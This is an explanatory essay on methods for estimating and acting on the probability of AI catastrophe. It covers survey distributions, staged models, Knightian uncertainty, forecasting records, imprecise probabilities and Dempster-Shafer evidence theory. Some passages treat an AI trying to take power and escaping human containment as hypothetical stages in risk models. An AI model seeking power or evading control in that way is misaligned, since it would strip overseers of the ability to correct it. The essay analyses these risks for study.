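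Even when each person's answers are kept together, disagreement between people is different from any one person's uncertainty. Another critic described two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks that something like a coin toss will decide humanity's fate. The second thinks that making AI safe is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Their distributions are very different, but a survey that asks only for a percentage records the same answer for both. If everyone in the sample gave 50%, Bates's method would report no uncertainty, even if all of them held the second view.

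Bates did not let respondents state a distribution, because he planned to generate distributions from the spread of their answers. Some told him they could not answer accurately without one, since their credence was concentrated around two separate values. His curve therefore shows how much a self-selected group of forum readers disagreed. It represents the range of worlds we might live in only if their disagreement is about as wide as a well-informed person's uncertainty would be.

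### Planning for two kinds of world

Bates argued for keeping the distribution because a high-risk world and a low-risk world call for different strategies, so a plan designed for the average may suit neither. He compared such a plan to making trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI to prevent a catastrophe. In a low-risk world, they might treat AI roughly as governments treat natural pandemics, with modest precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. This argument does not depend on the 1.6% figure.

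In the forum discussion, he gave a more useful example. A homeowner hears that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year because of faulty wiring, and buys expensive insurance. Then a builder explains that houses wired by a man named Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year, and all the others 1%. If there is about an 18% chance that Smith did the work, the average is still 10%. But the homeowner now has a reason to find out who did it. If it was Smith, they should rewire the house or sell it, and if it wasn't, they can cancel the extra insurance.

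This is a good reason to keep the distribution, and it is compatible with the argument for a single number, which applied only to choices made without first learning more. If a house is known to have a 10% risk, there is nothing to investigate. A fire in the first year would also raise the chance that Smith did the wiring from 18% to about 92%, whereas someone sure that the risk was 10% would regard the fire as bad luck.

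Bates therefore advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, which he said might save trillions of dollars of unnecessary protection. He compared simulations with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35% to find the most informative stage, and singled out whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. Experts and non-experts also disagreed most about this stage, with averages of 75.9% for the experts and 57.0% for the whole sample. Elsewhere, however, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives the difficulty of making AI safe as the best early indicator. Both findings suggest where opinions differ most, but neither shows that research could settle the question in time.

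The advice also assumes that the simulated worlds differ in facts that funders could discover but not change. The critic from the FTX Foundation pointed out that the same 10% risk can be divided in many ways:

- an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%
- an even chance of 1% or 19%
- a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%

The same mean risk of 10% can be divided into high-risk and low-risk cases in different ways, and which division is useful depends on what a decision-maker can influence. Suppose a quarter of survey respondents think safe AI is no harder to build than unsafe AI, and the rest think it is practically impossible. If the difficulty is a fixed technical fact, safety work may achieve little in either case. But perhaps the difficulty depends on who builds the systems, because only well-funded developers can afford safety teams. Safety work could then make the favourable case more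 likely, for example by influencing who can build AI. We can't tell from the survey which interpretation is right, so a large share of low-risk worlds is not by itself evidence that reducing the risk has little value.

### Uncertainty about the stages themselves

All of this concerned uncertainty about the parameters of Carlsmith's chain, with the chain itself held fixed. Several readers again raised the "multiple stage" objection to the chain, and one added that sampling makes the problem worse. He predicted that the same survey would produce a much higher risk estimate if the model included many separate routes to catastrophe.

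Suppose the six stages in the earlier example are instead safeguards that must all work for humanity to survive, each with a probability of working that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The arithmetic is the same, but now the mean probability of survival is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%. The risk of catastrophe is above its mean of 98.4% in 57 of the 64 combinations. Whether most possible worlds look safe or doomed therefore depends on whether the modeller multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster or of the steps to safety.

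Bates had made one small test of this by merging two pairs of stages, leaving four. He found somewhat fewer very low risks, and the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. But the four-stage model was still a chain, so the test could not answer the objection. He agreed that the structure deserved its own essay, and he narrowed some of his claims to make clear that they covered only catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI.

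He wrote that essay for a later contest run by Open Philanthropy, arguing that researchers had worked hard on the numbers in AI risk models but neglected the structure. Carlsmith's chain is like a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes. In Bates's new model, the outcome depends on which of three things happens first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, the discovery of a reliable way to make AI safe, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war.

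He fixed each stage at its mean probability, so that nobody could attribute the result to his sampling method, and drew only the dates at random from the answers to his 2022 survey. Including the race lowered the risk from 9.8% to 6.7%, a reduction of about a third. Some of that reduction reflected other disasters rather than safe outcomes. The reduction was smaller if AI arrived early. Moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

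Here the spread in dates changes the mean probability of catastrophe. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution in 2060. A model that used only those medians would always have the solution arrive a few years too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, so sampling the dates produces some cases in which it arrives in time. The probability of catastrophe depends on which event comes first, and replacing each date with its median loses some of that information. Sampling the stage probabilities independently did not change the mean.

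The 6.7% estimate is still fragile. The model treats the solution as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, and Bates acknowledged that progress on safety may come in steps and depend more on money or expertise than on time. He did not claim his model was better than Carlsmith's in general, and he expected specialists to find other structural assumptions with effects at least twice as large.

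## The case that no probability is warranted

Someone has to supply probabilities before they can be averaged into a single number or kept as a full distribution. Some writers argue that no one can do this for an AI catastrophe, or at least that governments should not act on the figures people have offered.

### Risk and uncertainty since 1921

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight sought to explain where business profits come from. A firm can pool losses that are regular enough to measure and treat them as a fixed cost, so bearing them earns no profit. Knight called these cases "risk". He reserved "uncertainty" for judgments based on partial knowledge, to which he thought objective probability did not apply.

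In his *Treatise on Probability*, from the same year, John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. His best-known statement on uncertainty comes from a 1937 article, though Sunstein dates it to 1921. Keynes counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time as uncertain in his sense, life expectancy as only slightly uncertain, and roulette as not uncertain. Of the uncertain matters he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people must act anyway, so they assume the future will resemble the present, trust current prices or copy the majority. He thought all three habits were liable to fail.

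Sunstein defends the idea of Knightian uncertainty against economists such as Milton Friedman, who followed Savage in holding that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Sunstein accepts that an observer can work out probabilities from people's choices, but he replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, which doesn't show that the dogs never face uncertainty. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. Sunstein sees no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

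This reply does not refute Savage's theory, because Savage never claimed that a personal probability had to be well founded. But it does show that a person's ability to give a number when pressed is a poor reason for a regulator to use it.

Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare". Regulators can usually set bounds on a probability even if they can't choose a value within them, and sometimes they need no probability at all. If some use of AI would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake wherever in that range the benefit falls. Such a comparison can't settle the question when the possible harms extend to human extinction and the possible benefits to trillions of dollars.

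For such cases some theorists recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks this is reasonable when people lose little by avoiding the worst case, but he warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth and health. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by ruling it out. When both amounts are large, as they may be for AI, it is hard to see how a regulator could weigh them without some idea of how probable the worst case is.

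Many writers on climate change cite Knight to justify refusing to give probabilities. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, argues that they have misread him. Later in the book they cite, Knight says that "objective" and "subjective" probability could serve as names for risk and uncertainty. He was writing before Frank Ramsey showed how to measure a person's degrees of belief from their choices, so he had no method for quantifying subjective probability. On Cooke's reading, Knight's "uncertainty" is what people now call subjective probability.

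Cooke describes a method that infers a person's probabilities from their choices between prizes. Someone who would rather receive $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup than if the United States wins thinks a French victory is more probable. An analyst can compare an event in this way with combinations of roughly equally likely events to narrow the person's probability for it to any precision, provided their preferences are consistent.

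Cooke also shows that using words instead of probabilities makes it hard to tell how likely several claims are to all be true. A 2010 report on climate change expressed high confidence, meaning at least an 8 in 10 chance, in each of six statements. If each has exactly an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are related. A six-stage AI risk estimate has the same problem if its author will only call each stage "likely".

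Cooke acknowledges that degrees of belief are personal, and that people with different beliefs converge only under certain conditions, by updating on the same observations. When experts disagree, he wants analysts to combine their judgments according to how well each has performed on questions with known answers. Critics say no such test exists for AI catastrophe.

### Reference classes, theories and track records

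The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to those the restrictions would harm, such as companies that benefit from openly released AI models. They do not object to people estimating the risk privately or as research. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

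The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Insurers can do this for car accidents. They must decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice may change their estimates by only about 20%. For AI extinction, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

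A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a tested theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no comparable theory covers either.

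That leaves personal judgment backed by a good record. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at predicting elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

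They add that a forecasting record would not reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, the better one would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These figures overstate the difficulty, because forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions, and much of the luck then affects them equally. On the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, which is still far more than one person could reasonably make.

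Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that some scoring rules encourage forecasters with a wide range in mind to report its higher end. In a footnote, they explain that such rules reward reporting the mean, while a person's "true belief" might be closer to the median. This argument is weak, since the mean is the right number for a single bet.

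Their later writing relies less on the unreliability of forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say they have "not tried to quantify probabilities" and make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reports that they still contrast AI risk estimates with the accident data used to set insurance prices.

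*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues mainly from the drawbacks of restricting AI. It says that a restriction based on harm that has not yet happened needs a stronger justification, especially if other measures would work. It prefers strengthening society's defences, for example by testing the security of hospitals and power grids. It also predicts that restricting access would gain only a few months before similar capabilities become widely available. This is also a forecast about AI, but people can observe the outcome within months.

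### Possibilities nobody has listed

Even a forecaster with a good record has to know what the possibilities are. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers a model in which humanity survives if any one of four things happens:

- technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research
- powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity
- people can detect and disable dangerous systems

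If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Grossi identifies two kinds of uncertainty that the model leaves out, one of which is state-space uncertainty, or doubt about whether the list of possibilities is complete. The model's creators suggest adding an entry for "other survival stories", but someone has to give it a probability. At 50%, the risk falls to 3.125%. If the entry contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39% instead. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the extra entry either a number or a range, and that the same is probably true of the overall risk.

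The second conclusion goes too far. In this model, ways of surviving that nobody has thought of can only lower the risk, so if the four original figures are right, the risk is between 0 and 6.25%. The argument does show that treating unlisted possibilities as equally likely cannot settle which value in that range is right, because the result depends on how they are counted.

Option uncertainty is doubt about what an act would lead to. Grossi imagines that an alarming accident persuades governments to halt AI research, and funding ends. Somebody builds a powerful system anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself, and the tools for controlling it are out of date because the research stopped. The attempted ban has therefore made a later safeguard less likely to work. A model that records only whether the ban succeeds leaves out this effect.

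This matters for policy because a government needs to know how much its action would change the risk, and it cannot learn that from a single probability of catastrophe. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but they would still need to do the deflecting. For asteroids, one can calculate what the risk would be without human action and use that as a baseline. AI has no such baseline, since people create the risk, and companies already work to make their systems controllable because customers want that.

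### When evidence does not bring estimates together

A more technical objection from 2026 is that, even within Bayesian reasoning, probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are "non-canonical". A probability is canonical if every reasonable scientific approach would give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact qualifies, because astronomers agree about how asteroids move and new observations narrow the estimate. People disagree, however, about which processes will determine whether AI causes a catastrophe.

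Suppose two people agree that one theory of AI development implies an 80% risk and another implies 2%. The first person is 90% confident in the pessimistic theory and 10% confident in the other, which makes their overall risk estimate about 72%. The second person has the reverse confidence levels, so their estimate is about 10%. Under Bayes's rule, new evidence shifts confidence between the theories only if it was more likely under one than the other. If both theories fit the history of AI equally well, another year of similar evidence will leave the two people at 72% and 10%. Some evidence may even widen the gap. If a new model finds thousands of software flaws, one person may raise their estimate because they see the capability as dangerous, while the other lowers theirs because the model could help fix the flaws.

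The definition of the catastrophe can add to the disagreement. Existential catastrophe is often defined as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no amount of elapsed time can confirm that humanity will never recover. Two people who would call a loss permanent at different points are estimating the probabilities of different events. This objection applies less to human extinction because extinction is easier to recognise.

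The argument is weakest where it assumes that the rival theories predict the same evidence. One critic replied that arguments about AI catastrophe rest on claims about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that there is already a lot of evidence about these. Each case has to be checked to see whether that evidence favors one theory over another. If it doesn't, the theories' supporters could agree in advance on some intermediate event and on which way it should move both estimates. The argument also leaves each person free to bet on their own credence, but it undermines the idea that other people have a special reason to adopt either figure.

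### Why a distribution does not meet the objection

The critics' doubts also apply to the shape of a wide distribution given in place of a single number. In the example of the two theories, each person could report a distribution with weights on 2% and 80%, and they would still disagree about the weights. The choice of shape matters most in the tails, where there is the least evidence.

The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed about this in the case of climate change. Suppose that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has an even chance of warming the planet by more than 3°C, and a 15% chance of warming it by more than 4.5°C. Both a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a "fat-tailed" curve, whose probabilities fall much more slowly at the extremes, can match these figures. The bell curve gives warming above 10°C a chance of less than one in a million, while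 one common type of fat-tailed curve gives it 1.4%. It is hard to tell from observations of ordinary warming which curve is right.

In 2009 Weitzman showed that just being unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread can produce a fat tail. If the harm to people also grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, it would then be worth giving up almost everything to avoid the worst cases. Weitzman did not take this conclusion literally. He thought analysts would have to limit the possible loss, but the answer could then depend heavily on the limit they chose. Nordhaus replied that the infinite result requires special assumptions about both the tail and the value people place on avoiding extreme losses. He added that governments can change course as they learn more about the climate.

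The upper tail of a distribution over the probability of an AI catastrophe can determine its mean, even though the mean can't be infinite because no probability exceeds 100%. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the right figure is 1%, and otherwise thinks it is "higher". If "higher" means 12%, the mean is 2.1%, but if it means 90%, the mean is 9.9%. If they can't justify choosing between 12% and 90%, using a distribution doesn't make their estimate better founded.

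### Acting without a number

Defenders of probabilities reply that governments can't avoid taking a position on the odds. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100. A government that cares about expected costs and refuses to pay for it is acting as though the risk is below 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point by comparing AI to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. It argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

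Refusing the safeguard implies a risk below 5%, but that could mean 4% or one in a million. This reply therefore gives governments a reason to judge only whether the risk is above or below some threshold, which is easier than giving a precise figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the worry that a tiny probability of an enormous disaster could be used to prohibit almost anything. It answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because they reject those probabilities.

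In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. They regard their objection as a practical one about using particular estimates in public policy, and accept that better evidence could in theory answer it. Someone can therefore hold that every uncertain event may be given a probability and still think that present estimates of extinction risk from AI should carry little weight in law.

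But doubt about the estimates does not favour inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether policies should also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so confident that restricting AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

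A safeguard whose only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe will fail the "negligible" test however small its downsides, even if the risk is 50%. For such safeguards, the rule has the same effect as setting the probability close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the rule by arguing that people who want to restrict freedom must carry the burden of proof. This is a claim about political legitimacy, and a reader who gives more weight to preventing catastrophe could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting.

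### The chance that the argument is wrong

One way to respond to doubts about a model is to include them in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start with a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

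P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Flaws of this kind can lie in the underlying theory, the model built from it or the calculations. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one type of lithium. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

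Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicists who assessed its safety had concluded that there was no significant risk. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify a figure that low without a further argument.

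The assessment did contain several independent arguments for safety: that small black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Having independent arguments reduces the chance that they all fail together. But the safety case for an earlier collider contained a serious flaw that went unnoticed for five years. The flaw was to treat the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe its destruction.

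Doubt about an extremely low estimate almost always raises it. Ord and colleagues note that doubt would likewise lower an extremely high estimate. Estimates of AI risk often lie in between, so doubt could move them in either direction.

If there is an even chance that the six stages behind Carlsmith's original 5% are the wrong description of the problem, the overall risk also depends on the risk in that case. If that risk is 1%, the overall risk falls to 3%. If it is 40%, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. The formula requires a value for this risk but gives no way to estimate it. Ord and colleagues admit that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what value to give P(X|not A), and Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the risk that would exist if it were wrong. Someone who declines to guess can still use the formula with every value from 0 to 100% for that term,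 which in this example gives an overall risk of between 2.5% and 52.5%.

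## Intervals, belief functions and ambiguity aversion

A government that accepts only that the risk lies between 2.5% and 52.5% has to decide whether to pay 5 units for a safeguard that would prevent a loss of 100. The safeguard is worth 2.5 units at the bottom of the range and 52.5 at the top, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to buy it. The government needs a rule for acting on a range, or another way to record what the evidence supports.

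### Acting on a set of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a set or interval of probabilities that someone uses in place of one number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker with no statistics or theory about what strangers carry in such bags might say only that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is between 10% and 80%.

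Elga rejects this answer, but many philosophers and statisticians think it is right. James Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Isaac Levi thought that a precise judgment could be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley regarded lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. On their view, even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time should give a range if they had the same evidence as the onlooker.

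The best-known rule for acting on such a range comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who published it in 1989. The person works out an act's expected utility under every probability in the set, scores the act by the lowest result, and chooses the act with the highest score:

Value of an act = the minimum, over all probabilities in the set, of its expected utility

Without the safeguard, the government's worst expected loss is 52.5, so it should buy at any price below that. This is less extreme than the maximin rule that Sunstein discusses, which would justify paying almost 100 however small the risk. But the government would make the same choice if the range ran from 52% to 52.5%, because only the top of the range matters here. An analyst who widens the range out of modesty therefore makes the government more cautious without new evidence of danger.

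A staged estimate makes this worse. If each of six stages has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the product lies between one in a million and 53%. The rule uses the 53%, which requires every stage to be at its highest value. That combination had a 1 in 64 chance in the earlier example, but a set without weights cannot represent how unlikely it is.

Levi proposed a more permissive rule. Leaving aside some further conditions, it allows any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. At a price of 5, the government may either buy the safeguard or refuse it. This fits the idea that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it gives an official little help in deciding what to do.

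### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for acting on imprecise probabilities is satisfactory. He imagines someone offering you two bets, one right after the other, on a claim such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, you care only about money, and your opinion about the claim won't change between the offers. Elga's main premise is that a rational person will accept at least one bet, because refusing both leaves them $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not the claim is true.

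Anyone with a single probability passes this test, because they will want Bet A if they put the claim below 60% and Bet B if they put it above 40%. But suppose your probability is a range from 10% to 80%. The worst expected value of Bet A is a loss of $5, at 80%, and the worst for Bet B is a loss of $7.50, at 10%. If you apply the worst-case rule to each bet separately, you refuse both and give up the certain $5 from taking both. Levi's rule also permits this, since one probability in the range supports the first refusal and another supports the second. A funder could make the same mistake by rejecting two research programmes, one useful only if safe AI is hard to build and the other only if it is easy.

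One repair Elga considers is to bet as though your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. This prevents the double refusal, but you must then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. It is hard to see how evidence too vague to justify a probability of 45% could justify that price.

Your range could instead narrow when you act. Refusing Bet A would then commit you to a probability between 60% and 80%, so you would accept Bet B. Elga objects that you would be changing your mind about the weather without learning anything about it. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain.

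A third repair leaves your beliefs unchanged but forbids you to refuse both bets, either because you planned to accept Bet B when you refused Bet A or because refusing both is an irrational sequence of choices. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from Bet B whether or not they were offered Bet A earlier, so he doesn't see why the earlier offer should change what they may do now.

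The argument depends on the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, and Elga admits that he has no further argument for it. Levi accepted that his rule could permit refusing both. He thought that forbidding this would make people too rigid in their judgments of probability over time.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Planning ahead solves the problem for the worst-case rule, at least with these two bets. Someone who has accepted Bet A will add Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a worst expected value of −$5. Someone who foresees this should accept Bet A, because refusing it would lead them to refuse Bet B as well and end up with nothing. Elga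 lists the worst-case rule among those that permit both refusals, but here it permits them only for someone who ignores the second offer when deciding about the first. Levi's rule permits both refusals even if the person looks ahead.

Elga says that each rational person must have a precise probability, but he doesn't claim that the evidence always determines which one. On his view, two people could look at the same evidence about AI, settle on 10% and 72%, and both be rational. Knowing that both figures were precise wouldn't help a regulator choose between them.

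### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Evidence theory, which grew out of work by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, measures how much evidence supports a claim and how much supports its opposite. The two amounts need not add up to one. Lohn proposes using it for AI risk and explains it with a murder case. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Her testimony gives the jury 80% support for his guilt but none for his innocence, because if she is unreliable, it isn't evidence either way.

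Lohn would have each expert on AI risk give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I]. Two measures follow from it:

Belief in catastrophe = C

Plausibility of catastrophe = 1 − N = C + I

For his die with one star, two blanks and three unseen faces, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A star has a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6.

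A single probability can hide large differences between triplets. In one study of disagreement about AI risk, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by ignoring I and dividing C by C + N. The 25% could then come from either of these:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0], which means that the expert has no ignorance and strong evidence against a catastrophe. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25.
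- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means that the expert knows almost nothing. Belief is 0.001, but Plausibility is 0.997.

The two groups could even have the same Belief. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] have equally little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species have driven others to extinction, and the sceptics to the view that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the groups probably differed on the evidence for a catastrophe as well as the evidence against it.

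The second triplet also shows a weakness in the conversion, which gets 25% by assuming that the unknown 99.6% divides in the same proportion as the 0.4% the expert knows about. Splitting the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give almost 50%. An expert that ignorant has little reason to prefer either method, so the triplet may be more informative than any probability calculated from it.

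### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain there will be a catastrophe and 85% certain there won't, and another is 20% certain there will be and 80% certain there won't. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If their evidence is independent, the analyst starts by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| First expert | Second expert | Product | Result |
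|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.03 | Agree on catastrophe |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | No catastrophe, 0.8 | 0.68 | Agree on no catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | No catastrophe, 0.8 | 0.12 | Conflict |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.17 | Conflict |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule and Ronald Yager's rule handle this conflict differently.

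Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest by dividing it by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042, and belief in no catastrophe becomes 0.68 / 0.71, or about 0.958. No weight is assigned to ignorance, so the plausibility of catastrophe is also 0.042. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer from even prior odds. The result is lower than either expert's figure because each has independent evidence that mostly points away from a catastrophe.

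Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance. The combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. The combined estimate includes 29% ignorance, although neither expert reported any. Lohn thinks this may be the better choice when experts conflict because each has only some of the relevant information.

Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Many people who estimate AI risk have read the same arguments, so multiplying their triplets would count those arguments more than once. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, in which the analyst takes the geometric mean of each part across the triplets and rescales the results to add up to one. When nobody reports any ignorance, this is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds, and for these two experts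 it gives about 17%.

An analyst who had heard only "15%" and "20%" could also have assigned the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, which gives [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. This treats neither expert as having any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief rises to 0.32.

| Reading of the 15% and 20% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is evidence against, from independent sources | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
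| Remainder is evidence against, from independent sources | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Remainder is evidence against, from shared sources | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |
| Remainder is ignorance, from independent sources | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |

These differences affect whether the government should buy the safeguard, which is worth its price of 5 only if the risk is above 5%. A government that treats the combined figure as a probability would refuse it at 4.2% and buy it at 17%. With Yager's result, 5% lies between Belief and Plausibility, so the government again needs a rule for acting on a range. Answers to Lohn's two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, would at least show whether the experts meant the remainder as evidence or as ignorance, but an analyst would still have to ask where the evidence came from.

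Lohn also lets the analyst discount an expert. If the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The experts now conflict little, so the two rules give similar Beliefs, 0.078 under Dempster's and 0.076 under Yager's. Both are higher than either expert's discounted Belief, whereas the undiscounted combinations were lower than either expert's original Belief. Trusting the experts less therefore raises the combined Belief in a catastrophe from about 4% or less to nearly 8%, because the discount weakens the evidence against one.

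Lohn concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to an accidental AI catastrophe and 1% to none, while another assigns 99% to a deliberate one and 1% to none. If the two kinds of catastrophe exclude each other, the experts agree only on "none", which has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01. Dempster's rule rescales this weight to 1, so the combined result is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Yager's rule would instead assign 99.99% to ignorance.

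He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, but they could be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. There have been no AI catastrophes to test either kind of estimate against, and Lohn says the main purpose is to describe and communicate risk better.

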